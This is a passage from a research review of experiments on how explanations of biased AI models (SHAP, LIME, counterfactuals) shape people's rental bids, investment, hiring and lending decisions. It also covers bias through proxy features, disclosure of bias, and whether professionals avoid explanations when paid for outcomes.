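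The researchers reported only the average effect of explanations over the two models, which is hard to interpret. If people copy the weight they see, explanations should widen the gap with the high-bias model and do almost nothing with the low-bias one, which gave race hardly any weight. In the matched pair, people who saw the high-bias AI with explanations differed significantly from both low-bias groups, and those who saw it without explanations did not. But the two high-bias groups did not differ significantly from each other, so this is at best suggestive evidence that explanations did their harm by revealing the weight on race.

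### Disparate interaction

A biased price model can affect bids in two ways. It may predict lower prices for Black hosts, and people may follow those predictions as closely as any others. People may also follow a low prediction more closely when the host is Black than when the host is White. Researchers call this second effect *disparate interaction*, meaning that AI advice influences people's decisions more for one group than for another.

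To measure it, Wang and colleagues calculated how far the AI had pulled each bid towards its own prediction:

$$I = \frac{b-c}{a-c}$$

Here *b* is the participant's bid, *a* is the AI's prediction, and *c* is the average bid on the same listing by people without an AI. Suppose people without an AI bid $140 on average and the AI predicts $120. A participant who bids $130 has moved halfway from $140 to $120, so the influence is 0.5. If the same participant bids $134 on a White host's listing with the same *a* and *c*, the influence is 0.3, and the disparity is 0.2.

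When the AI's prediction was lower than the unaided bid, the median disparity was −0.004 with the low-bias model and 0.092 with the high-bias model (*p* < 0.001), so the high-bias model moved bids for Black hosts about nine percentage points further towards its prediction than bids for White hosts. When the AI's prediction was higher than the unaided bid, the low-bias model raised bids more for Black hosts than for White hosts, with a median disparity of 0.166, but this advantage disappeared with the high-bias model (*p* = 0.035).

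The evidence that explanations also work through disparate interaction is weaker. Explanations raised the disparity for low predictions from 0 to 0.045, a marginally significant increase (*p* = 0.061). Wang and colleagues concluded that disparate interaction partly accounts for the effect of explanations on bids, but they inferred this from the two sets of results and did not test the causal chain.

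They suggested that the explanations may have led people to justify the bias as a hidden pattern in the data. That would make sense for participants who wanted to know what hosts really charge and had no other way to find out. The colours could also simply have drawn attention to the host's race. To distinguish these accounts, researchers would need to measure how much weight people give to each feature before, during and after they see the explanations.

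### How explanations changed the weights people used

In *Expl(AI)ned*, Bauer, von Zahn and Hinz (2023) measured these weights in an experiment with 607 lay participants on Prolific. Each participant played an investor deciding whether to entrust ten units of money to a borrower. The investor's money doubles if the borrower repays and is lost otherwise, so an investor who cares only about expected earnings should invest whenever repayment is more likely than not. The borrowers were real people who had made their choices in an earlier study. Participants saw ten facts about each one, including gender, siblings and scores for traits such as patience, competitiveness and agreeableness.

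The experiment had three main stages:

1. Participants decided about ten borrowers alone.
2. They decided about 20 new borrowers with an AI's prediction, and about half of the participants also saw LIME bars, green for evidence of repayment and red for evidence against it.
3. They decided alone about the ten borrowers from the first stage again, in a new order and without being told that they had seen them before.

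Nobody learned how any investment had turned out until the end, so participants could not learn from results.

One can't observe directly how much a person cares about patience, but one can infer it from many choices. The researchers used a regression to estimate how much the chance of an investment changed when a borrower scored one standard deviation higher on a trait, with the other traits held constant. They then compared the change in this weight among people who saw explanations with the change among people who saw only predictions. Subtracting one change from the other removes the effect of having an AI at all. An earlier version of the paper, Bauer, von Zahn and Hinz (2021), gives these weights in percentage points:

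| Trait | Predictions only: alone → with AI | With LIME bars: alone → with AI | Effect of the bars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competitiveness | −3.9 → −1.9 | −3.4 → −9.7 | −7.9 |
| Patience | +3.1 → +0.5 | +3.7 → +4.8 | +3.9 |
| Agreeableness | +8.1 → +4.9 | +8.4 → +0.8 | −4.1 |

(The last column comes from a joint regression, so it differs slightly from what one gets by subtracting the others.)

The model relied most on competitiveness, which counted against a borrower. It gave patience a fairly large positive weight and agreeableness almost none. People who saw the bars shifted their own weights towards the model's on all three traits. Those who saw only the predictions gave all three traits less weight than before, presumably because they relied partly on the prediction instead.

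### Confirmation bias

Some of these changes remained in the third stage, when people decided without the AI. People who had seen explanations put about 149% more weight on competitiveness than at the start and 59% more on patience, but their weight on agreeableness returned to roughly its original level. People who had seen only predictions showed no significant lasting changes. Despite its size, the lasting increase for competitiveness was only marginally significant in the comparison that the 2021 version reports.

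Bauer and colleagues interpreted this asymmetry as *confirmation bias*, the tendency to accept information more readily when it supports one's existing beliefs than when it contradicts them. Participants already believed that competitive people were less likely to repay and patient people more likely, and the explanations matched these beliefs. They had also considered agreeableness the most important trait, which the explanations contradicted. They followed the explanations on this point while the bars were on the screen but did not change their minds.

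A second experiment tested this interpretation more directly with 153 German property professionals, who had an average of almost 14 years' experience in the industry. They estimated the price per square metre of flats in Frankfurt and Cologne that differed only in city, whether they had a balcony, and the local share of Green Party voters. Before and after the main task, they used sliders to state how many euros each feature added or subtracted, so the weights did not have to be inferred from their choices. In between, they priced eight flats without help, with an AI's prediction, or with the prediction and SHAP values in euros.

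The experts who saw SHAP values changed their stated weights by €299 on average. Those who saw only predictions changed theirs by €165, about the same as those who had no AI. The SHAP values had about 50% more influence on an expert's final belief when they had the same sign as the expert's original belief. If the expert had been highly confident in the original belief, the SHAP values had about three times as much influence when the signs matched. If the expert had been less confident, matching signs made no significant difference.

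The experts also used what they had learned where it didn't apply. In a final task, they priced a flat in Chemnitz, a smaller city in eastern Germany that had a very different housing market and was not in the model's training data. In a district with few Green voters, those who had seen explanations estimated €3,140 per square metre on average, compared with €5,141 for those who had seen only predictions. In a district with many Green voters, the averages were €6,092 with explanations and €4,600 with only predictions, although this difference was only marginally significant. Overall, the estimates of those who had seen explanations were not significantly less accurate.

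### The cost of counting a feature twice

In the investment game, adopting the model's weights made decisions worse. While the AI was present, participants who saw explanations chose the more profitable option in 57.5% of cases, compared with 63.1% for those who saw only predictions. Always following the AI would have produced the more profitable choice in 69.3% of cases. According to the 2021 version, explanations also raised the share of predictions that participants overrode from 22.6% to 27.8%.

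Many of the additional mistakes involved the most competitive borrowers. When the AI predicted that such a borrower would repay, people with explanations overrode it 46.5% of the time, compared with 21.2% for people without them. Those with explanations decided correctly in 53.5% of these cases, compared with 78.9% for those without. In both groups, the override rate and the accuracy add up to about 100%, which suggests that nearly all of these predictions were right and nearly every override was a mistake.

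A likely reason is that people counted the same fact twice. The AI's repayment prediction already included a deduction for competitiveness, so participants who marked a borrower down because of the long red bar penalised the trait again. The same could happen to a woman whom a lender's biased model approves despite a large deduction for her gender. The loan officer would see "approve" next to a long red bar for "woman", and might turn her down because of the bar. The explanation could then introduce discrimination into decisions where the model's own bias had not changed the result.

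The penalty also persisted once people no longer had the AI. Those who had seen explanations invested with the most competitive borrowers 44.7% of the time, compared with 54.7% for those who had not. These borrowers repaid in 77.4% of cases, almost as often as other borrowers (79.8%).

### Trust and gender in the investment game

Whether people adopt a model's weights may depend on how good they think the model is. To measure trust, the researchers paid participants for accurately guessing what percentage of the AI's predictions had been right. The average guess was about 71% with or without explanations. The 2021 version divided participants at the median guess of 75%. Among those who guessed at least 75%, explanations led to lasting changes in the weights they gave competitiveness and patience. Among the rest, the weights on both traits stayed about the same. Even the more trusting participants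 kept their belief in agreeableness.

This pattern is plausible but less certain than the main result. The researchers did not assign trust at random, and they measured it after people had started using the AI. Finding a lasting change in one group and none in the other also doesn't prove that the groups differ. Judging by the published standard errors, among participants who saw explanations, the trusting ones changed their weight on competitiveness more than the distrustful ones, by about 2.4 standard errors. Subtracting the changes among participants who saw no explanations shrinks the gap to about 1.6 standard errors, which could be due to chance.

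Trust in the AI's accuracy also differs from the fairness perception that Schoeffer and colleagues measured in the occupation task. People in that task who thought the AI was unfair overrode it more often, while people in the investment game who thought the AI was accurate learned more from its explanations. Both results are compatible with the idea that a loan officer who sees a bar for gender in an explanation first decides whether it reveals a flaw in the model or a fact about borrowers, but neither experiment tested this.

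The investment game included one protected feature, gender. The model treated being male as evidence against repayment, and Bauer, von Zahn and Hinz reported in the 2021 version that explanations increased the weight people put on gender by 4.9 percentage points. They don't interpret this estimate in the 2023 version. They explain in the online appendix that gender had a significant weight in only one of the two groups before the AI was introduced, so the groups may not have been comparable on gender. Most of the apparent effect also comes from the group without explanations, whose weight on gender shrank from −3.9 to −0.9, while the weight in the group with explanations grew only from −1.5 to −3.3. The experiments therefore show that people adopt the model's weights on some features, but they don't firmly establish this for gender.

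Bauer and colleagues nevertheless described how this could lead to discrimination. Suppose some recruiters believe women are less productive, and an explanation occasionally shows "woman" as negative evidence. These recruiters would take the explanation as support for their view and might apply that view to other jobs as well. Recruiters without this belief would probably not adopt it. The tool would then make prejudiced recruiters more prejudiced while having little effect on their colleagues, and a candidate's chances would depend more on who read the application. The researchers suggested that companies might show explanations of sensitive features only to developers who check the system for bias.

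### A hiring aid that reversed its own bias

Kuhl and Bush (2025), in *When Bias Backfires*, found that people who had used a biased AI with explanations later leaned in the direction opposite to its bias. Their experiment used *counterfactual explanations*, which name a change to the input that would have changed the result. For Ana, such an explanation might be that the model would have approved a smaller loan. Counterfactual explanations don't give the weight of any feature, so the experiment contrasts with the two on SHAP and LIME rather than attempting to replicate them.

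Participants played a hiring manager choosing between two candidates. They saw a computer-generated portrait of each candidate and scores for experience, education, references and soft skills. They made 20 choices alone, then 20 with an AI's recommendation, then 20 alone again. In each block, 14 pairs consisted of a man and a woman. The "AI" was a fixed rule. For half of the participants, it always recommended the man in these pairs, and for the other half, it always recommended the woman. Within each half, some people saw only the recommendation, while others also read that the rejected candidate would have been recommended with a higher score on one qualification.

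That explanation was false. The rule chose by gender, so a higher score in education would not have changed the choice. The explanation also never mentioned gender, so participants could discover the bias only by noticing a pattern across many pairs. When asked whether they had noticed anything about the tool, eight of the 294 participants whose data passed the quality checks mentioned a systematic bias. The question was optional and open-ended, so a few more may have noticed without writing it down.

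People followed the AI about 70% of the time when the candidates had comparable qualifications, and explanations did not significantly change this (*p* = 0.123). Explanations did significantly change how the AI's bias affected people's choices afterwards (*p* = 0.003). Kuhl and Bush compared how often participants chose the man before and after using the AI, in pairs where a man and a woman had equal total scores. People who had seen only recommendations shifted towards the gender that the AI had favoured, while people who had also seen explanations shifted towards the other one. The researchers did not report separate tests of whether each group had shifted at all, so the evidence that explanations changed the after-effect is stronger than the evidence that they reversed it.

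The result also rests on few choices. Only 130 participants, or 31 to 37 per group, saw a mixed pair with equal scores both before and after the AI. The gap between paired candidates' total scores had a standard deviation of about five points, so about one mixed pair in every 12 or 13 should be tied, or roughly one in each block. A participant's measured preference for men therefore often depends on one or two choices, and changing a single choice could move it from one extreme to the other.

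Kuhl and Bush suggested that the explanations provoked *reactance*, a resistance to attempts to influence one's choices. Since hardly anyone reported the bias, people would have to have been reacting to something they sensed but did not put into words. The explanations may also have made rejected candidates seem to have only narrowly missed out, though the experiment did not test this. Someone who repeatedly reads that a woman would have been chosen with slightly better references may start to think more highly of such women. The researchers did not present the reversal as a success, because people who favour the opposite gender among equally qualified candidates are still biased.

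### Whether the effects outlast the AI

| Experiment | Explanation | With the AI | After the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rental bids | SHAP colours | Larger racial gap | No significant difference between groups |
| Investments | LIME bars | Weights move towards the model's | Changes that agree with earlier beliefs remain |
| Property prices | SHAP values in euros | Not measured | Stated beliefs move towards the model's and affect another city |
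| Hiring | Counterfactuals | No significant change in adherence | Choices shift away from the AI's bias |

In the rental experiment, participants went on to bid on ten more listings without the AI. Wang and colleagues found no significant differences in racial disparity among the five groups, either in a new matched pair or across all ten tasks. They suggested that participants may have doubted the patterns the AI had found because they had received no feedback on their bids, and that ten tasks may have been too few to learn from.

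Bauer and colleagues' results cast doubt on both. Their participants also received no feedback on their decisions, yet kept some of the model's weights. The property experts saw explanations for only eight flats, and their beliefs still changed. But they saw exact amounts in euros for just three features, which are much easier to remember than shades of colour on 21 features.

The rental experiment may also have missed a lasting effect. It had about 90 participants per group, compared with about 300 in the investment game, and it drew the later listings at random from a larger pool, which adds noise. In the investment game, participants judged the same ten borrowers before and after, which makes small changes easier to detect. The lack of a significant difference in the rental experiment is therefore weak evidence that people's judgement had fully recovered. People may also be less willing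 to apply a racial discount on their own than when an AI recommends it, a reluctance they would not have about competitiveness or balconies.

### Why the experiments disagree

A feature's weight seems to mean something different in each task. A rental agent wants to predict what hosts charge, and a model trained on thousands of listings can plausibly do that better than the agent. If the model predicts lower prices for Black hosts, the agent can take this as information about the market, which it partly was in the New York data. Participants in the occupation task could judge the answer from the biography, so they had less need to rely on the weight the model gave the word "she". This could explain why visible race made bids less equal while visible gender made participants override stereotyped recommendations more often. But the two experiments differ in many other ways, and neither varied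 how easily people could check the answer.

Payment may have influenced whether people adopted the model's weighting. The rental and investment experiments paid people more for better predictions, which gave them a reason to use any pattern they believed in. Kuhl and Bush paid everyone £4.50 whatever they chose, so participants lost no money by favouring the candidate the AI had rejected. But Schoeffer and colleagues also paid for correct answers, and their participants moved away from the AI's advice when they saw gendered words, so paying for accuracy is not enough to make people adopt a biased weight.

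The visibility of the bias does not explain the pattern by itself either. The rental bids did not become more equal, even though the colours and the matched pair showed race openly. In the hiring experiment, almost nobody reported the bias, yet choices turned against it. What people see also depends on whether they read the explanation. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) found that participants often did not consider explanations in detail, especially when the AI's suggestion matched what they already thought. A recruiter who already prefers the man may never read why the AI recommended him.

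The type of explanation is the most obvious difference between the hiring experiment and the other two, and it probably matters. SHAP and LIME show the direction and strength of each feature, which is what someone needs to copy the model. A counterfactual about education contains nothing about gender that a person could adopt. Explanations written as sentences may have different effects again. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, they made people more likely to follow correct advice, and people corrected wrong advice about as often (40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them), while the LIME bars in the investment game drew people away from predictions that were usually right. None of these studies compared the formats on the same task, so the effect of format can't be separated from the effects of task, pay and visibility.

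If people do learn from the weights they see, they can pick up a bias even when the model doesn't display a protected feature. Officers who saw a red bar beside Ana's women's college could start to mark down its graduates without realising that they were treating women differently.

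## Bias that runs through proxy features, and what disclosure adds

Goyal and colleagues tested people's responses to a loan model that penalised graduates of women's colleges and to one that penalised women directly. Explanations helped people notice the direct bias but not the bias that ran through colleges, and in both cases explanations made decisions less equal. When the researchers then told participants about the bias, decisions became more equal again, but not measurably more equal than those of people who had seen neither explanations nor disclosure.

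### What a bar for a college leaves out

If Ana's lender deletes gender and its model penalises her college instead, the attribution on her file correctly shows an officer how much the college lowered her score. To recognise discrimination, the officer would also have to know two facts that aren't on the screen, that the college admits mainly women and that its graduates repay as reliably as similar people from other colleges. Direct discrimination is much easier to spot because, as *Proxy Discrimination in Data-Driven Systems* (2017) points out, one only has to see that the model uses a feature for the protected group.

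Some proxies are easy to recognise by name. Fortune (2018) reported that Amazon had abandoned a recruiting tool that learned to mark down CVs containing the word "women's" and graduates of two women's colleges. A proxy can also look like sound evidence. In *AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender* (2025), the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office alleged that the lender Earnest had scored applicants partly on the average loan default rate at their college, and that this penalised Black and Hispanic applicants more often than White ones. An underwriter who saw "default rate" in a feature-importance chart would have little reason to think of race.

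According to the office's settlement document, the *Assurance of Discontinuance*, Earnest used this variable in its refinancing model until September 2017, and its underwriters could in practice override the model until 2018. When staff declined an applicant, they chose the reasons from a menu, and several versions of it left out some of the educational variables that the model used. Earnest denies the allegations.

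A feature can also be a strong proxy even if its overall correlation with the protected feature is weak. Suppose that half of 1,000 applicants are women, and that 20 of those women attended a women's college. The correlation between gender and attendance is only 0.14 because attendance reveals almost nothing about the gender of the other 980 applicants, but it reveals the gender of the 20 who attended with certainty. Sharma (2026), in *Now You See Me Now You Don't*, therefore defines *proxy capacity* as the extent to which one can work out the protected feature from another feature, and measures it by that other feature's most revealing values rather than by an average.

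Sharma also adjusts for the size of the group. If 3% of all applicants belong to a minority but 40% of those from one postcode do, the postcode multiplies the odds of membership by about 22. In a pool that is half women, a college whose applicants are 95% women multiplies the odds of being a woman by 19. By this measure the postcode is the stronger proxy, although most applicants from it do not belong to the minority. An officer would probably recognise the college as a proxy but overlook the postcode.

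Several harmless-looking features can together form a proxy. Sonna and Grastien (2025), in *On Explaining Proxy Discrimination and Unfairness in Individual Decisions Made by AI*, give an example from a set of German credit records in which no unmarried woman had applied for a car loan. Their explanation for one man's good credit rating included his marital status and the purpose of his loan, but not his gender. Even so, it could apply only to men. They also proved that when such a link exists, two models can make identical decisions about every real person even though only one counts as biased under the usual test, which is to change the protected feature and see whether the decision changes.

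Even when the protected feature is displayed, a short bar beside it can be misleading. SHAP divides credit between correlated features according to the patterns the model has learned, so proxies can receive some of the credit that a causal analysis would assign to race or gender (Popoola and Sheppard, *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, 2026). In US mortgage data, *Decomposing Discrimination* (2026) found that SHAP attributed 0.8 percentage points of loan denials to race, while its causal analysis estimated a direct effect of 1.9 points and another 6.1 points through features such as credit scores and debt. In a test on census income records, *FairLint-DL* (2026) found a SHAP importance of only 0.010 for race but a parity ratio of 0.564 between racial groups. The paper suggests proxies as the reason, though real income differences in the records could also contribute.

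A proxy's importance ranking can also depend on chance. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that if a proxy and another feature are strongly correlated and about equally important, an audit of a single trained model has a roughly even chance of flagging the proxy. Retraining the same model from a different random start could move the postcode from third place to eighth.

### A loan task with gender or a university on the screen

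Goyal and colleagues recruited 369 people in the US through Prolific and kept the 350 who failed at most one attention check. Each participant judged 20 loan applicants, in two rounds of ten, on a five-point scale from "definitely late" to "definitely complete". They saw the model's prediction and five facts from the real loan record, such as the loan amount and the applicant's occupation. They also saw either an invented gender or an invented university, but never both. The researchers assigned universities so that women's colleges had mostly women, while most mixed colleges had a fairly even balance. All were liberal arts colleges with similar national rankings, so participants had no obvious reason to consider the women's colleges worse.

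Some participants saw the model's feature weights as bars in both rounds, and others saw only its predictions. Nobody mentioned fairness until the first round was over. Participants then rated the model's fairness and read one or two disclosures before the second round.

The *bias disclosure* introduced the four-fifths rule and told participants that the model had just predicted on-time repayment for 60% of the men and 40% of the women. The *correlation disclosure* warned that a system can discriminate against graduates of women's colleges even without data on anyone's gender, and included a chart of how strongly each university was associated with women or men. Participants who saw universities but not this chart read a general warning about proxies that used postcodes and race as the example.

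| Feature shown | Disclosed after the first round | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | Bias | 51 people | 68 people |
| University | Bias | 45 people | 69 people |
| University | Bias and correlation | 48 people | 69 people |

In each round, the model predicted on-time repayment for two of the five women and three of the five men, which gives a parity ratio of 0.67.

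A participant who followed every prediction except one would score 1.0 if the exception was accepting one more woman or turning down one more man. If it was turning down one more woman, the score would drop to 0.33. One person's score is therefore very weak evidence of how that person treats women, and only averages over many participants are informative.

Averaging the scores also causes a smaller problem. If one participant accepts two women and three men and another accepts three women and two men, together they have treated the groups equally, but their scores of 0.67 and 1.5 average 1.08 rather than 1. Changes in the acceptance rates are easier to interpret, so the table below gives both. After correcting for the number of tests, Goyal and colleagues required a *p*-value below 0.0175 for significance. Significant changes are in bold, acceptance rates are in percentage points, and the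 fairness rating runs from 1 to 5. The researchers did not report acceptance rates for the last comparison.

| What changed | Feature shown | Fairness rating | Women accepted | Men accepted | Parity ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explanations added | Gender | **−0.89** | **−13** | −4 | **−0.13** |
| | University | +0.11 | **−7** | 0 | **−0.10** |
| Bias disclosed, no explanations | Gender | −0.29 | +6 | 0 | +0.09 |
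| | University | −0.21 | +3 | +1 | +0.04 |
| Bias and correlation disclosed, no explanations | University | **−0.42** | +8 | +1 | +0.06 |
| Bias disclosed, with explanations | Gender | −0.01 | **+8** | +2 | +0.09 |
| | University | **−0.43** | **+7** | 0 | **+0.10** |
| Bias and correlation disclosed, with explanations | University | **−0.66** | **+10** | −3 | **+0.16** |
| Explanations and bias disclosure, against neither | Gender | **−1.01** | | | +0.01 |
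| | University | **−0.27** | | | −0.03 |
| Explanations and both disclosures, against neither | University | **−0.46** | | | +0.03 |

### Explanations without disclosure

When gender was visible, explanations made people much more aware of the bias. The fairness rating fell by almost one point, and the share of participants who named unfairness as a reason for disagreeing with the model rose by 33 percentage points. Yet the share of women these participants accepted was 13 percentage points lower. With five women per round, that is about two fewer women accepted per round for every three participants.

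When the university was visible, explanations did not significantly change the fairness rating, but participants still accepted seven points fewer women. The explanations made this model seem more predictable, by 0.69 points on a five-point scale. Participants apparently felt they understood how the model worked but did not notice its bias. Those who trusted AI more in general also rated this model as fairer, and they made less equal decisions whichever feature they saw.

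The fall in parity matches the rental experiment, where explanations widened the racial gap in bids. It fits less well with the occupation task, where people who considered the AI unfair overrode it more often. In the loan task, explanations made people consider the gender model less fair but also made their decisions reflect its bias more. Noticing discrimination did not lead people to correct it, at least when they had no independent way to judge whether an applicant would repay.

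Participants still treated women and men more equally than the model did, with or without explanations, but the explanations led them to correct less of the model's gender disparity.

### Disclosure with and without explanations

Disclosure without explanations changed participants' opinions of the model more than their decisions. Participants who saw universities but no explanations rated the model as significantly less fair after learning about both the bias and the link between universities and gender. However, the parity ratio did not change significantly in any group without explanations. Goyal and colleagues suggest that these participants knew about the problem but lacked the information to decide which predictions to reverse.

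In the groups with explanations, disclosure led participants to accept significantly more women, by seven to ten percentage points. The parity ratio rose significantly among participants whose explanations showed universities, by 0.10 after the bias disclosure and 0.16 after both disclosures. Among those whose explanations showed gender, it rose by 0.09, which was not significant under the stricter threshold (*p* = 0.046).

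These results are weak evidence that disclosure works only in combination with explanations. In the gender groups, the estimated gain was 0.09 with or without explanations. In the university groups, the gains were larger with explanations by 0.06 and 0.10 (about 1.0 and 1.6 standard errors), so chance could account for either difference. The groups with explanations were also larger and started from a lower ratio, which left them more room to improve.

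Every participant received some disclosure before the second round, so the study cannot separate the effect of disclosure from the effects of practice and of the survey between rounds. The survey asked whether the system was fair across genders and which features might have led to bias. Those questions alone could have prompted some people to treat women more favourably.

In the last rows of the table, people who had explanations and disclosure were more aware of the bias than people who had neither, but their parity ratio was about the same. In the university groups, explanations had lowered the ratio by 0.10 and the disclosures then raised it by 0.10 or 0.16, so disclosure mainly offset the drop from explanations. This gives a lender that already shows explanations a reason to add disclosure, but the experiment provides no evidence that a lender showing neither would make its officers'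 decisions fairer by adding both. The estimate for both disclosures is uncertain enough, however, that a gain of up to about 0.10 is possible.

Disclosure also requires someone to have measured the model's bias and identified which feature carries it. A lender with that knowledge might do better to fix the model. Goyal and colleagues acknowledge this, but note that many organisations can't change a model they rent from a supplier, and that attempts to remove bias can be superficial. Sharma proposes altering a proxy so that it reveals less about group membership but still helps predict repayment. For example, a lender could cap the recorded length of an applicant's credit history, since a very long history reveals that the applicant is old.

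### What participants wrote about colleges

In each round, participants explained four of their decisions in their own words. When they were shown no explanations of the model, those who mentioned a university relied on their own impressions. One had never heard of Kenyon College, and another thought a mixed college was not very prestigious, although the model counted it in the applicant's favour.

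People who saw the feature-importance bars tended to agree with the model. One wrote of a women's college graduate, "The applicant didn't go to a good college", while another noted that a mixed college "is listed as a good one". Since the colleges had similar rankings, these judgements most likely came from the bars. Participants had turned a statistical penalty for women into a belief about college quality, which is easier to defend than a belief that women don't repay loans.

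After the bias disclosure alone, few participants mentioned universities. One of them suspected that Bryn Mawr was a women's college but did not know how to tell from the chart whether the prediction was discriminatory. After the correlation disclosure, many participants criticised the weight on women's colleges, and some reversed predictions because of it. Others struggled to remember which colleges were mixed. Showing the bias beside each case might help, and *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026) tested such charts in a parole task.

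Some people noticed the bias and followed the model anyway. One wrote that "if the AI is discriminating it probably has a good reason to". Many others acknowledged the bias and then chose "neutral", which the researchers counted as agreement with the model. So when the model predicted "late", they counted a participant who refused to penalise a woman for her college but felt unsure about the loan as turning her down. This rule may explain some of the gap between what people noticed and what they decided, but it is unclear how much because Goyal and colleagues did not publish counts of the comments.

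Participants who tried to ignore gender faced another difficulty. The model used 14 features from the loan records, but the screen showed only five, so adding up the bars other than gender would not give the score the model would have produced without gender.

### Why agreement with the bias counted as accuracy

By the researchers' measure, explanations made decisions more accurate, by four percentage points when gender was visible and two when the university was. This does not mean that people became better at judging borrowers. Goyal and colleagues had assigned genders to the loan records so that 40% of the women and 60% of the men repaid on time, and they scored decisions against probabilities that included this pattern. In terms of odds, which are the chance of repaying divided by the chance of not repaying, the calculation is

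$$\text{odds of repaying} = \frac{\text{odds from the other features} \times \text{odds from gender}}{\text{overall odds}}$$

Suppose that half of all borrowers repay, so the overall odds are 1, and that an applicant's other features suggest a 55% chance of repayment, or odds of 1.22. If the applicant is a woman, multiplying by the odds from gender, 0.4/0.6, gives 0.81, or a 45% chance. For a man with the same profile, multiplying by 0.6/0.4 gives 1.83, or a 65% chance. Turning the woman down and approving the man therefore both count as the better decision. If the researchers had assigned gender at random, both applicants would have had a 55% chance, and turning the woman down would have counted against the participant.

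Real lending records could contain such a pattern because women were in fact less likely to repay (perhaps because they were paid less), or because earlier discrimination had distorted the records. If the cause is earlier discrimination, as the researchers intended, the accuracy score is measured against biased data, and a higher score can mean only that people followed the bias more closely.

The same problem affects the results for disclosure. When participants with explanations learned that the gender model was biased, they rejected five percentage points fewer of the applicants who would repay and approved five points more of those who would not. Overall accuracy hardly changed. Participants seem to have traded one kind of error for the other, but the study can't show whether they overrode the wrong recommendations, because the invented link between gender and repayment partly determined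 which recommendations were wrong.

### Whether people notice bias in different displays

Goyal and colleagues used one style of bar chart, and a clearer display might have made the bias easier to see. *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?* (Kaufman, Endres and colleagues, 2025) compared six displays in surveys of 818 people, most of whom had little or no experience with machine learning. Each participant saw explanations of loan recommendations from a model that used age, education, occupation, working hours and sex. The main model strongly favored men, recommending loans for 24% of men and 1.4% of women in the test data, a parity ratio of about 0.06. One of the seven screens showed, side by side, a man and a woman whose other features were identical but who received different recommendations.

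To measure comprehension, the researchers asked what the model would decide, which feature mattered most, and which features pushed towards yes or no. To measure perceived bias, they asked four yes-or-no questions about each screen, including whether the model was fair and whether it used potentially discriminating factors. Trust combined participants' views of the model's accuracy with their willingness to let it decide about themselves and others. The table shows average scores for the 438 people in the first six surveys:

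| Display | Comprehension | Perceived bias | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME bar chart | 41.2 | 14.2 | 50.2 |
| SHAP waterfall (stacked arrows) | 39.7 | 12.6 | 52.0 |
| SHAP force plot (a single bar) | 38.7 | 15.0 | 45.8 |
| ELI5 (a coloured table of contributions) | 36.3 | 13.9 | 51.4 |
| Ceteris-paribus profiles (graphs of how the prediction changes with one feature) | 23.9 | 10.5 | 58.3 |
| Anchors (if-then rules) | 23.0 | 11.9 | 53.9 |

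The first four displays state each feature's contribution directly, while the last two leave viewers to infer it. People understood the first four far better and also perceived more bias with them. But the highest possible bias score is 28, from four questions on each of seven screens, and even the force plot scored only about half of that. The score is a rough measure of whether people noticed discrimination, because two of the four questions asked only whether the model used all the features it should and no unnecessary ones.

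People who understood the model better tended to trust it less, although the correlation was modest (−0.28). A statistical analysis linked this to perceived bias. Each point of comprehension went with 0.27 more points of perceived bias, and each point of perceived bias went with 2.35 fewer points of trust. Multiplying the two gives 0.63 fewer points of trust for each point of comprehension. Once the analysis accounted for perceived bias, comprehension had no significant relationship with trust.

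Kaufman and colleagues then ran three experiments to test whether these links were causal. The effects below are in standard deviations:

| Change | Comprehension | Perceived bias | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding explicit contributions to the ceteris-paribus graphs | +0.68 | +0.22 | −0.26 |
| Replacing the biased model with a fairer one | −0.16 | −0.33 | +0.44 |
| Changing the design to make bias less noticeable | −0.07 | −0.27 | +0.20 |

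The second experiment is encouraging because people trusted the model more when it became fairer. In the third, the model stayed the same, but a more complicated display made people see less bias and trust the model more. Developers can also build explanations that completely hide a model's use of a protected feature, as Popoola and Sheppard describe.

Participants in these surveys never decided whether to grant a loan, so lower trust might not have led to fairer decisions. In the experiment by Goyal and colleagues, the participants who saw explanations of the gender model became the most critical of it, but they accepted fewer women.

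The surveys also tested only direct bias. Sex appeared on every screen, and some participants considered even the fairer model discriminatory because its inputs included sex and age. They may have been reacting more to the feature's presence than to how the model used it. If a college had served as a proxy for sex, a clearer display might have improved comprehension without making the bias more noticeable. The loan experiment suggests this, since explanations made the university model seem more predictable but no less fair until the researchers told participants about its bias.

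## Incentives, professional overseers and the law on human oversight

Most of the experiments so far showed people the explanation whether or not they wanted it. At work, a loan officer may have to click to see it, and may choose not to look if it could reveal that the software marked Ana down for being a woman. The officer may also recognise the discrimination and follow the advice anyway, because the bank pays bonuses for loans that borrowers repay. Two experiments examined these motives, one with online participants who allocated real loans and one with hiring and banking professionals. The results matter for European law, which relies on human overseers to limit the harm that AI systems do.

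### Loan decisions with an optional explanation

In *Preference for Explainable AI*, Chan (2026) asked participants to act as loan officers for a private US lender and compare two unemployed people who had each asked for $10,000. *Employees Aren't Questioning AI Advice Enough* (Rand, 2026) reports that 2,512 people took part, and that the AI put one borrower's risk of default below 10% and the other's above 90%. Participants could follow the AI and fund only the low-risk borrower, or override it and fund both. The lender would carry out the decisions of randomly selected participants, so the decisions had real consequences.

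Before collecting the data, Chan (2025), in *Preference for Explainable AI Experiment*, registered a design that varied five things:

| What varied | Versions |
|---|---|
| Pay | A fixed bonus, or a bonus that depended on repayment |
| Access to the explanation | Always shown, never shown, or optional |
| Hint about an optional explanation | None, that the AI might use financial factors, or that it might use demographics |
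| Content of the explanation | A vague description of the AI, the same plus SHAP results for financial features, or the same plus SHAP results for race and gender as well |
| Visible difference between the borrowers | Race and gender, or an odd or even phone number |

Some participants could also choose whether to see the AI's prediction. About 80% did, but only about 45% of those offered an explanation looked at it, according to the Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Explanations on Mute*, a summary of the paper's December 2025 version. People whose bonus depended on repayment were more likely than the others to look at the prediction and less likely to look at the explanation. Altiorem's *Preference for explainable AI*, another summary, reports that they were 8.8 percentage points more likely to avoid the explanation. Among participants who had received the hint about demographics,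 the gap was about ten points, according to the Harvard summary.

Chan interprets this as *wilful ignorance*, which means avoiding information to act in one's own interest with a clearer conscience. The effect of the repayment bonus faded when Chan framed the explanation as purely financial or when the borrowers' demographics were hidden. If participants had simply disliked extra reading, the content of the explanation should not have mattered.

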